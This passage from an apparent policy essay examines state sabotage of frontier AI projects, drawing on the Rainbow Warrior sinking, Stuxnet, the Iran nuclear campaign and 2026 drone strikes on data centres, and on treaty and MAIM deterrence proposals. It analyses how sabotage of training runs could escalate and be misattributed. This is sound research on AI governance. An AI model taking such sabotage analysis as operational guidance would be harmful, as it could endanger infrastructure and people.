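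New Zealand's police had meanwhile arrested two of the agents, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, who were posing as Swiss honeymooners. French newspapers contradicted the inquiry. In September the defence minister resigned and the prime minister admitted that French agents had sunk the ship. In November Mafart and Prieur pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and a New Zealand court sentenced them to ten years in prison.

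France then obstructed some of New Zealand's exports to put pressure on its government. The two countries asked the UN secretary-general to settle the dispute, and in July 1986 he ruled that France must apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million. He also ruled that the agents must spend three years at a French military base in the Pacific, but France took both home early. In 1990 an arbitration tribunal found that France had broken the agreement and recommended that it pay $2 million into a fund for friendship between the two countries. France also compensated Pereira's family, and paid Greenpeace $8.1 million after a separate arbitration.

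France was held only partly accountable. Several other agents escaped and never stood trial. In 2005, nine years after President Mitterrand's death, *Le Monde* published an account by the former head of the intelligence service, who wrote that Mitterrand had personally approved the operation. But the injured state, the family of the man killed and the ship's owner all received an admission of responsibility and money.

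After Stuxnet damaged equipment in Iran, neither Iran nor the owners of the infected computers received an admission of responsibility or any money. The only known prosecution over the operation came from an investigation into who had told reporters about it. James Cartwright, a retired American general, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI in that investigation, and President Obama pardoned him three months later.

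The difference came mainly from how the attacks were carried out and what the victims wanted known, not from which attack was worse. The French agents had to travel to Auckland, hire a van and sleep in motels, which gave the police leads. New Zealand also wanted the truth to come out, whereas Iran had reasons to play down the damage. If a government hacks a data centre from its own territory, the victim's police have nobody within reach to arrest. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and a decade later none of them had stood trial.

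If a government carries out sabotage by extorting an engineer, the police can arrest her, but not the agents who threatened her family from abroad. Arresting her would solve the crime without holding that government accountable.

Openness doesn't guarantee accountability either. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. President Clinton publicly took responsibility and his officials said the factory was linked to chemical weapons, but much of their evidence later looked weak. The owner sued, and in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed his case because courts may not second-guess a president's decision to attack. Still, because the attack was public, he knew whom to sue, and journalists could examine the evidence and embarrass the officials who had relied on it. A company whose model failed for unknown reasons would not know whom to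 sue or have any official justification to challenge.

### Disclosure, review and compensation

One reply is that a government can act secretly now and admit it later. Cole, in *Covert Operations Just War or Dirty Hands*, describes a view of this kind, based on Michael Walzer's argument that political leaders sometimes have to do wrong to prevent something worse. On this view, leaders who order certain covert operations must later confess publicly and explain why they thought the operations were necessary. The confession would at least clear an engineer who had been wrongly blamed.

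Governments often acknowledge covert actions very late, though. The CIA did not formally acknowledge its part in the 1953 coup in Iran until 2013. In Northern Ireland, Freddie Scappaticci helped to run the Irish Republican Army unit that punished suspected informers, while allegedly informing for the British army himself. A criminal investigation, Operation Kenova, examined his role in beatings and killings. According to *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* (Dudai, 2023), British authorities curtailed the investigation for fear of embarrassment, and investigators were about to recommend prosecuting Scappaticci when he died in April 2023.

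A fixed deadline for disclosure might work better for AI sabotage than for traditional spying. A human source may need protection for life, but AI developers change their code so often that a hacker's way in may be useless within a year. A law could require the government to tell the victim after a year unless a judge agreed to an extension. Officials planning an attack would then know they would soon have to defend it to the people it harmed. Without a legal deadline, the government could choose to disclose only its successes.

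David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, argues that someone with proper authority should approve intelligence operations and record the decision, so that courts and Parliament can examine it later. Fabre accepts that a state able to regulate its intelligence services in this way has a moral duty to do so. For AI sabotage, a judge and technical experts could independently review the evidence before the attack.

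A secret reviewer usually hears only one side. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders say the government corrected or withdrew weak applications before the judges ruled. Since 2015 the court has been able to hear independent lawyers in important cases. Those reviewing sabotage could likewise appoint someone to argue for the targeted company, which couldn't be invited without revealing the operation.

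Reviewers would also have to look at operations together. Dudai argues that recruiting a few informers can be justified even though recruiting many does unacceptable harm. If security services often blackmail gay men in a hostile community, people there start to suspect every gay man of informing. Similarly, a judge might approve pressure on one Chinese researcher in California after another without noticing that laboratories had begun to distrust all Chinese researchers.

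Having to compensate the victims of mistaken attacks would give a government a financial reason to check its intelligence carefully. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected projects, a state that attacked every project its agencies flagged would hit 95 harmless ones. If each attack cost the victim $100 million, the state would owe $9.5 billion. A neutral country could pass on the money if the state wanted to remain anonymous. But then nobody could question the state's reasons for attacking, and a rich state might come to treat compensation as a fee for permission to sabotage others.

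### Sabotage as treaty enforcement

States could also agree on limits to AI development and authorise sabotage only against those who broke them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

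Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attack. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must also publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

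The treaty would make states much more accountable than MAIM does. The victim would know the rule beforehand and would eventually learn who had attacked it and why. The enforcers would be bound by the same limits, so a state couldn't lawfully wreck a rival's project while racing ahead with its own. But the treaty requires the statement about an attack only "as soon as security permits" and sets no deadline, so a cautious intelligence service could withhold it indefinitely.

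#### Who decides

Under the draft, the state that wants to attack decides whether to do so. An executive council reviews the action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Initially, the council's only members are the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. If the United States wrongly sabotaged a laboratory in India, the council apparently couldn't condemn the sabotage unless the United States agreed.

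Any other member can complain that a state has misused Article XII, and that state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. An earlier version of the treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, also required the council to report its review to a conference of all the members. Scher and colleagues' text leaves out this requirement, which would have let the other members see how the council reached its verdict. India could therefore ask the United States for an explanation and receive one, but it could not force any further action.

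#### On what proof

The treaty doesn't define "credible evidence", but it treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. A state that wanted to attack therefore wouldn't have to prove what its rival intended, only that the rival had done something like starting a training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Such limits are more precise than the red lines proposed under MAIM.

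The drawback is that the limit also covers projects that aren't dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit. A company that secretly repeated this work would probably threaten nobody, but it would become a lawful target under the treaty. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

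Forbidden research is harder to prove, since a few people with ordinary computers might do it. It is also harder to prove that somebody is about to break the rules. The treaty allows inspections at 24 hours' notice, but the council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would also gather their own intelligence, and either might attack on evidence that no inspector had checked.

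#### Whether excluded states could accept it

A state that joins the treaty consents to enforcement against itself. Article XII allows members to attack states that stay out, even without their consent, and a state that withdraws can still be attacked. The treaty also denies non-members access to powerful AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that members needn't themselves enforce the ban against non-members, but must assist or at least not impede "reasonable measures" by others.

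This is legally doubtful. A treaty can't normally impose obligations on a state that hasn't accepted it, and the UN Charter prevails over any other treaty its members sign. Two states can't give themselves a right to bomb a third by agreeing not to object to such attacks. Article XII appeals to the right of self-defence, but training a model isn't an armed attack.

The moral case is stronger. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, stopping it also protects the citizens of the state building it. A port may turn away a ship carrying plague even if the captain never agreed to its quarantine rules. But the captain can expect the port to apply the same rules to its own ships and to let him show that his crew is healthy. The treaty offers non-members much less, because only members can bring a complaint. *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (Gartin, 2023), a review in the CIA's journal,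 quotes Fabre's principle that we cannot claim a fundamental right that we deny to others. Inspectors would be able to confirm that an American company in a monitored facility was obeying the rules, while the only evidence about a company in a non-member state might be an accusation by an American or Chinese intelligence agency.

Scher and colleagues reply that almost every state would join once it understood the danger, especially if the United States and China led the way. With few states left outside, the treaty could more easily give them a hearing. It could let any state that was attacked take its case to judges from uninvolved countries, and it could publish the judges' findings. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to welcome this, but it would show other countries that the two were enforcing a rule and not simply protecting their lead.

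Another possibility is a "multi-sovereign" version of MAIM, in which an international organisation controls most of the world's advanced chips and every member can monitor dangerous projects and help to stop them. France or Brazil would no longer have to rely on the judgement of Washington and Beijing. But more states could also halt a harmless project by mistake. Suppose there are 30 members, and each has a 2% chance per year of wrongly deciding to halt a particular harmless project. If any member can act alone and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one halts it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If three members have to agree, the chance falls to about 2%. In practice, members would often share the same faulty intelligence, so the risk with three members would be higher than 2%, and a dangerous project could continue while they argued.

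## From covert sabotage to open war in Iran

Nobody has shown that any government has sabotaged a frontier AI project, so there is no record of what years of such attacks would lead to. The closest parallel is Iran's nuclear programme. For more than fifteen years, saboteurs attacked it with malicious code and explosives, and assassins killed its scientists. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed it openly. A larger war began in February 2026. By that December the war hadn't ended, and inspectors no longer knew where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

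### Iran rebuilds and hits back

When Iran agreed in November 2013 to freeze parts of its programme, it had about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before Stuxnet. This total includes those at Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. About 1,000 of the 19,000 were a newer model that enriched uranium faster than the fragile IR-1.

Iran also built up its own hackers. In August 2012 the Shamoon malware wiped drives at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Oil kept flowing, but the company had to disconnect from the internet while it replaced them. From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of 46 American financial institutions with traffic, so that customers couldn't log in. Previously unknown groups claimed the attacks, and one said it was protesting an American film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. American officials blamed Iran for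 both campaigns. In 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, saying they had worked for the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

In an April 2013 memo, which The Intercept published two years later, the NSA described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear programme. It also noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack four months before Aramco lost its data, and that Iran had evidently learned from it. This is one intelligence agency's opinion of an enemy, but the NSA had little reason to exaggerate in a private document how far Western operations had provoked Iran. If the memo is right, Iran retaliated mostly against companies that had nothing to do with Natanz.

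Meanwhile, the United States was preparing a much bigger cyberattack than Stuxnet. In February 2016 David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti reported in the *New York Times* that an American plan called Nitro Zeus would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and a war began. At its height the planning reportedly involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars, and hackers placed electronic implants in Iranian networks to prepare for the attack. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal.

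Officials saw Nitro Zeus as an alternative to full-scale war. It would have been less destructive than bombing the same power stations, but far less precise than the sabotage people admired in Stuxnet, because hospitals and waterworks also depend on the grid. An Iranian engineer who found foreign code in a power company's computers couldn't have known from the code alone whether it was meant for spying, limited sabotage or the start of a war.

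### Killings and explosions

Some of the attacks were lethal long before the open war. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins in Tehran killed four scientists whom reports linked to the nuclear programme, mostly with bombs attached to cars or hidden nearby. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived and soon headed Iran's atomic energy organisation. Israel killed him in June 2025. In November 2020 gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons programme. Most reports attribute these covert killings to Israel. The earliest came five months before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so the campaign did not escalate gradually from milder measures to graver ones.

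In July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Middle Eastern and Western sources told the *New York Times* that Israel had planted a bomb. Within months Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the mountains nearby.

Iran's parliament responded to Fakhrizadeh's death by passing a law in December 2020 that required the country to enrich uranium to 20% and cooperate less with inspectors unless other countries lifted their sanctions. Iran reached 20% in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the agreement that had let IAEA inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice.

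On 11 April 2021, while diplomats in Vienna were trying to revive the 2015 deal, a bomb destroyed the independent power supply that protected the Natanz centrifuges from blackouts. A senior Iranian politician said the attack had damaged several thousand of them. American and Israeli officials first attributed the blackout to a cyberattack. Iranian investigators later concluded that somebody had smuggled in about 300 pounds of explosives inside equipment Iran sent abroad for repair. Iran reported no casualties.

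Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. That is closer to a bomb than it sounds. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are of the kind that bombs need, and enrichment removes the others. If none of the useful atoms go to waste, those seven make up:

| Enrichment | Atoms left from the original thousand |
|---|---:|
| 3.67% (the limit in the 2015 deal) | about 191 |
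| 20% | 35 |
| 60% | about 12 |
| 90% (bomb grade) | about 8 |

At 60%, a plant has already removed about 988 of the 992 atoms that it would have to remove for a bomb.

Natanz recovered quickly. By mid-November 2021, the IAEA found that 36 of the 39 installed centrifuge banks were enriching uranium again. But its inspectors did not regain full access. Iran restricted their visits to Natanz after the explosion, citing security. After saboteurs attacked a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj in June, Iran removed the agency's cameras there, said it was investigating whether the attackers had used them, and blocked replacements for months.

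### The bombing of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection agreement, because since 2019 it had failed to explain nuclear material at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing first, and they have never seen the plant.

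Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites there on 22 June. These dates appear in an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت درباره برنامه* (2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

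The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). No act of sabotage had done nearly as much damage. But nobody could show that Iran had lost its uranium. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% just before the war, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

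Before the attacks, the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been bombed, the director general told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

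### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said the purpose of the new war was to prevent an Iranian bomb, though eight months earlier he had claimed that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The fighting has killed thousands of people.

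A ceasefire in April reduced the fighting, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum of broad principles for ending the war. The IAEA expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war has also hit nuclear sites. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

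By mid-November, the undamaged Bushehr power station was the only site in Iran that inspectors had recently visited. They couldn't verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had said in June that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but nobody had checked on the ground. In its report, the agency says inspectors can't rule out that Iran has diverted the material, but it doesn't claim that Iran is building a bomb.

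Iran now treats inspection as a danger. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military attacks, and The Business Times points out that military action has twice followed the agency's findings. The American government has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran has an interest in making this complaint, since it has uranium to account for. The complaint still matters for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to bring about inspections, whereas attacks on Iran gave its government a reason to refuse them.

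In mid-November, Nakhoul and Irish (2026) reported in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that each side was acting as if it could outlast the other. The stalemate continued on 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. American warships were blockading Iran's ports, Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, and Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

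### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The explosions damaged buildings and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems then soaked some of the equipment.

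Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that one accident shouldn't disable two of them. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Three major Emirati banks, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and the data company Snowflake reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers elsewhere barely noticed, which AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts with earlier software faults at Amazon that disrupted services around the world.

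The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, though TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) gives no evidence beyond their statement. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), Amazon announced on 15 September that it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them.

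Governments responded to Iran's bombardment as a whole, of which the strikes on data centres were a small part. The UN Security Council condemned the attacks on Gulf states in Resolution 2817, and the UAE and Bahrain joined other Gulf states in attacking Iran. Investors may have reacted to the data-centre strikes in particular. By September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for its part of a very large data-centre complex planned in Abu Dhabi, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), although the delay could have other causes.

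Hendrycks and colleagues place attacks of this kind on the kinetic rung of their escalation ladder, but Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project. The Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon did computing for the American military there, and Amazon declined to comment. The data centres became targets because of a war that had already begun, so we can't infer from the attacks whether the threat of missiles would make a government abandon an AI project.

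They do give some evidence of how vulnerable the buildings are. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about hypersonic missiles, but slow drones were enough to keep a data centre closed for more than six months. The power supply is also vulnerable. According to the IAEA (2026), a drone damaged an electrical installation at Barakah, the UAE's nuclear power station, on 17 May, and the station then needed its diesel generators. People with no part in the conflict were also affected when they couldn't access their bank accounts in March.

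### Whether sabotage postponed the war or prepared it

In January 2009 Sanger reported that Israel had asked President George W. Bush the previous year for bunker-busting bombs and permission to fly over Iraq to attack Natanz. Bush refused, and told the Israelis about new covert efforts to sabotage the programme. In 2012 he added that American officials had wanted Israel closely involved in Stuxnet partly to convince its leaders that it was working and that they should give up the idea of a strike. If sabotage helped delay an Israeli strike, it gained time for diplomacy. Israel didn't bomb Natanz until 2025, and in the meantime the 2015 deal reduced Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium from several tonnes to 300 kilograms.

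The delays that sabotage caused directly are too short to explain this. Stuxnet cost Iran two years at most, and Natanz had nearly recovered from the 2021 explosion in seven months. So if sabotage postponed the war, it must have done so mainly by persuading Israeli leaders to wait. But Ehud Barak gave other reasons for waiting in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015. He said that he and Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to strike in 2010, 2011 and 2012, when they were defence minister and prime minister. First the head of the armed forces doubted that his forces were ready, then two ministers hesitated, and finally a joint exercise with American troops got in the way. Barak's account may be self-serving, but he had no obvious motive to leave out Stuxnet if it had changed his mind.

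The opposite view is that sabotage helped bring about the war. Iran answered the attacks of 2020 and 2021 by enriching uranium to higher levels, moving work into mountains and restricting inspectors. Those measures alarmed Israel and the United States, which could then cite them as reasons to bomb. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says Iran built underground because the United States and Israel had threatened to attack.

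But Iran was already digging at Fordow before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so the worm can't be what led it to build inside a mountain. It began breaching the 2015 deal in 2019, after Trump had abandoned the deal and reimposed sanctions, but before the explosions at Natanz. The move to 60% enrichment is the easiest to blame on sabotage, because Iran announced it two days after the bomb at Natanz. The effect of sabotage on inspections is harder to judge. The IAEA lost some cameras and visits because of it, but inspectors were still at work almost every day until June 2025. They lost nearly all their access only after the open bombing.

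Years of secret attacks may also have made open ones easier to accept, but this is uncertain. The United States voted to condemn Israel for bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, but in 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. This could be because people had got used to attacks on Iran, because Iran had uranium close to bomb grade, or because Israel and Iran had already exchanged missiles openly over the war in Gaza in 2024 and both had survived. Many governments still condemned the strikes of 2026, so any change in attitudes has limits.

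Sabotage could have postponed one war and made a later one more likely. Stuxnet was secret and apparently killed nobody, and negotiations followed it. The bomb of April 2021 went off during negotiations and gave Iran a reason to enrich further. This account seems better than saying that sabotage only postponed war or only made it more likely, but the evidence for it is mostly the order of events.

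Government records could show whether it is right. Israeli cabinet minutes from 2008 to 2012 might reveal that ministers put off a strike because they believed sabotage was working. Iranian papers might reveal whether officials had decided on 60% enrichment before the explosion and used the explosion as an excuse. Minutes from early 2025 would show whether Israeli and American leaders saw bombing as the next step after sabotage, or turned to it because of Iran's weakened air defences and what they believed about the uranium. Most of these documents will stay secret for decades.

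Even complete records would leave us with one case. Suppose that without sabotage the chance of war would have been 10% a year, and that sabotage halved it to 5%. The probability of what happened, which was fourteen years of peace after Stuxnet's discovery and then a war in the fifteenth, is

0.95¹⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 2.4%.

Now suppose the reverse, that the chance would have been 5% a year and sabotage doubled it to 10%. The probability of the same history is

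0.90¹⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 2.3%.

These percentages are invented, and the real risk surely changed from year to year. But with these numbers, a policy that halved the risk of war would fit Iran's history almost exactly as well as one that doubled it.

More cases would help only if they were comparable. Governments sabotage the programmes they fear most, which are also the ones they are most likely to bomb. A list of sabotaged programmes would therefore include many wars even if sabotage had no effect, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't. A fair test would compare equally feared programmes, only some of which had been sabotaged. Other governments feared the programmes of Iraq, Syria, Libya, Pakistan and North Korea, but these countries had different enemies and allies, and very different chances of surviving an attack.

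## How sabotage of AI projects could escalate

One country's history is too little evidence to tell whether sabotage makes war more likely. But researchers have studied hundreds of other cyber operations, and most did not escalate. Whether attacks on a frontier AI project would escalate as rarely depends on how one strike leads to another.

### How one strike leads to another

Sabotage could escalate most simply through retaliation. An equal exchange of attacks can leave the leader in an AI race worse off, even though responding in kind is often enough to settle a dispute. Karl Mueller writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state losing the race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If Chinese hackers ruin the best American training run and American hackers ruin the best Chinese one, the United States loses the more valuable model. To deter another attack,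 Washington would probably have to threaten something China values more than its AI, such as its ports or power grid.

A victim can also mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack. The power station that supplies a data centre may also supply an air base. If sabotage cuts the power, officers at the base won't know whether the target was a language model or their radar. The victim may also blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. If Russian hackers spoiled an American training run during a quarrel over Taiwan, the US might well suspect China, and Russia would have no reason to correct the mistake.

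Governments may strike early because they fear losing the chance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project is dangerous. If its hackers attack today, they have an 80% chance of success. In three months the government will know whether the project is dangerous, but the rival will have improved its security and the hackers' chance of success will have fallen to 20%. If they attack now, the chance that the project is dangerous and survives is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If they wait, it is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Attacking now means a 70% chance of attacking a harmless project, but a frightened government may prefer that to a fourfold increase in the risk. If it waits and learns that the project is dangerous, it may feel it has to use missiles.

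*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give people a chance to question whether intelligence reports are accurate.

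Sabotage also pushes its victims into behaviour that looks threatening. A company that finds an intruder will seal off its laboratory and move its best work somewhere safer. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this hardening as evidence of a bid for dominance if the state also refused to negotiate, but after an attack it is very weak evidence. Suppose that 90% of states bidding for dominance would harden their projects after an attack, and 80% of other states would too. An attacker that had put the chance of a bid at 30% should then raise it only to 32.5%. If it treats the hardening as proof, it will escalate in response to something its own attack caused.

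### The record of cyber operations

*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, examined publicly known cyber operations between rival states. It found that victims usually responded at a similar or lower level of severity, if they visibly responded at all. A later version of the data covers 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions such as flooding a website with traffic, and 35 degraded the target's systems more seriously. Only about one in twenty operations won any concession from the victim.

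Experiments support the same conclusion. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) asked groups of Americans how their country should respond to a hypothetical attack, varying the means of attack between groups but keeping the effects comparable. People were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done as much damage as a conventional one. Schneider had already found similar restraint among officials in war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, where players were reluctant to answer even severe cyberattacks with military force. These results are suggestive at best, because survey respondents and players know that nobody will really die, but they are consistent with what governments have done.

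Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that the limits of cyber weapons explain the pattern. Hackers may need months to get into a system, so a government often can't hit back hard at short notice. They also can't be sure what their code will do, the damage is usually limited and temporary, and an attack may expose access that was useful for spying. For these reasons, the Lonergans argue, hacking is a poor way to escalate, and a government can even use it to avoid escalating. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

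One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, after what it described as an attempted cyberattack. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the alleged cyberattack didn't start the fighting.

### Keeping quiet to avoid a wider war

Secrecy may also help prevent escalation. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes conceal each other's covert operations as well as their own, because leaders find it harder to hold back once the public knows. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters against American aircraft. American intelligence knew about them, partly from hearing Russian on the radio, but Washington kept quiet for fear that Americans would demand action against the Soviet Union. Moscow kept the pilots away from territory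 where the enemy might capture one.

This is the best argument for making sabotage of AI projects deniable. If American officials privately concluded that China had spoiled a training run, they could complain through diplomats or retaliate modestly, without senators calling for missile strikes. That still leaves the objection that secrecy lets states escape accountability. The secrecy about Soviet pilots in Korea also kept the truth from the families of the airmen they shot down.

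The silence over Korea also depended on conditions that may not hold in an AI race. Both governments knew what was happening, whereas a government whose training run fails may not know that anyone attacked it. Both could also keep most of the evidence secret. Evidence of an attack on an AI project could leak more easily, because AI engineers work for private companies, change jobs and talk to reporters. Since 2023, American rules have also required listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. A company that lost a billion-dollar model might therefore have to tell its shareholders before its government had decided how to respond.

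### Whether the record applies to AI projects

None of these studies covers an attack on a project that a government thought would decide its survival. Stuxnet is the closest case, but it damaged a programme that Iran could rebuild.

The small number of destructive operations is another problem. Even if none of the 35 in the later dataset led to war, the record can't firmly exclude an 8% risk of war per operation, because at that risk there would still be about a 5% chance (0.92³⁵) of all 35 passing without one. The real risk was probably much lower. But a saboteur who wanted to stop a determined rival might have to attack repeatedly, and ten attacks at 8% each would carry a 57% chance of war.

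The Lonergans think that cyber operations seldom escalate largely because the damage they do is limited and temporary. This explanation is more worrying than the statistics on past restraint, because MAIM depends on sabotage that can stop a project. If hackers delay a company's project by two days, its government can easily let the matter go, but the project will also continue. A year's delay, in a race the country's leaders think they must not lose, would remove the main reason for restraint.

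Other reasons for restraint would remain. Participants in Kreps and Schneider's experiment held back even when they thought the damage was equal, so they seem to care about how an attack is carried out as well as how much harm it does. In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are so obvious. James Fearon suggests in the same collection that hacking could even make peace slightly more likely, because when a military system fails, commanders can't tell whether the enemy broke it or they made a mistake, so they will be less confident that a complicated attack would work.

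One act of sabotage would probably not start a war, but Mueller worries that something smaller than a war can grow into a small war, and then into a big one. He advises governments not to launch secret preventive attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for the consequences of being discovered.

### A training run fails

Fearon's uncertainty about the cause of a failure is less reassuring when a government has to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose an American company's training run fails, and Washington must judge whether China sabotaged it. Runs fail 20% of the time by themselves and 90% of the time when somebody sabotages them. American officials had thought that sabotage was 10% likely. Now imagine the same failure after China has announced an escalation ladder, which has led the officials to raise that estimate to 40%. Out of 100 runs, they would expect:

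| | Sabotage thought 10% likely | Sabotage thought 40% likely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sabotaged runs that fail | 9 | 36 |
| Other runs that fail | 18 | 12 |
| All failures | 27 | 48 |
| Share of failures caused by sabotage | 33% | 75% |

Before the announcement, officials in Washington would think the failure was probably an accident, and afterwards they would think China was probably responsible, even though the evidence from the data centre was the same. China might not have changed its behaviour. If it still sabotaged only one run in ten, two-thirds of failures would be accidents, while officials in Washington would believe that three-quarters were attacks.

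Defenders of MAIM can reply that a precise threat would also help Washington judge when not to suspect China. If Beijing had threatened only projects engaged in intelligence recursion, and the company was training an ordinary model, an accident would be the more likely explanation. But this would work only if the two governments agreed on what counted as recursion and each believed that the other's hackers were following the policy.

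An investigation might not settle the question either. Suppose the company finds foreign code in its network. Spies would leave such code behind even if they didn't intend to damage anything. If investigators would find it in every case of sabotage and in half of the cases without sabotage, finding it raises the probability of sabotage from 33% to 50%, or from 75% to 86%. To be more certain, they would need evidence that somebody had changed the training itself.

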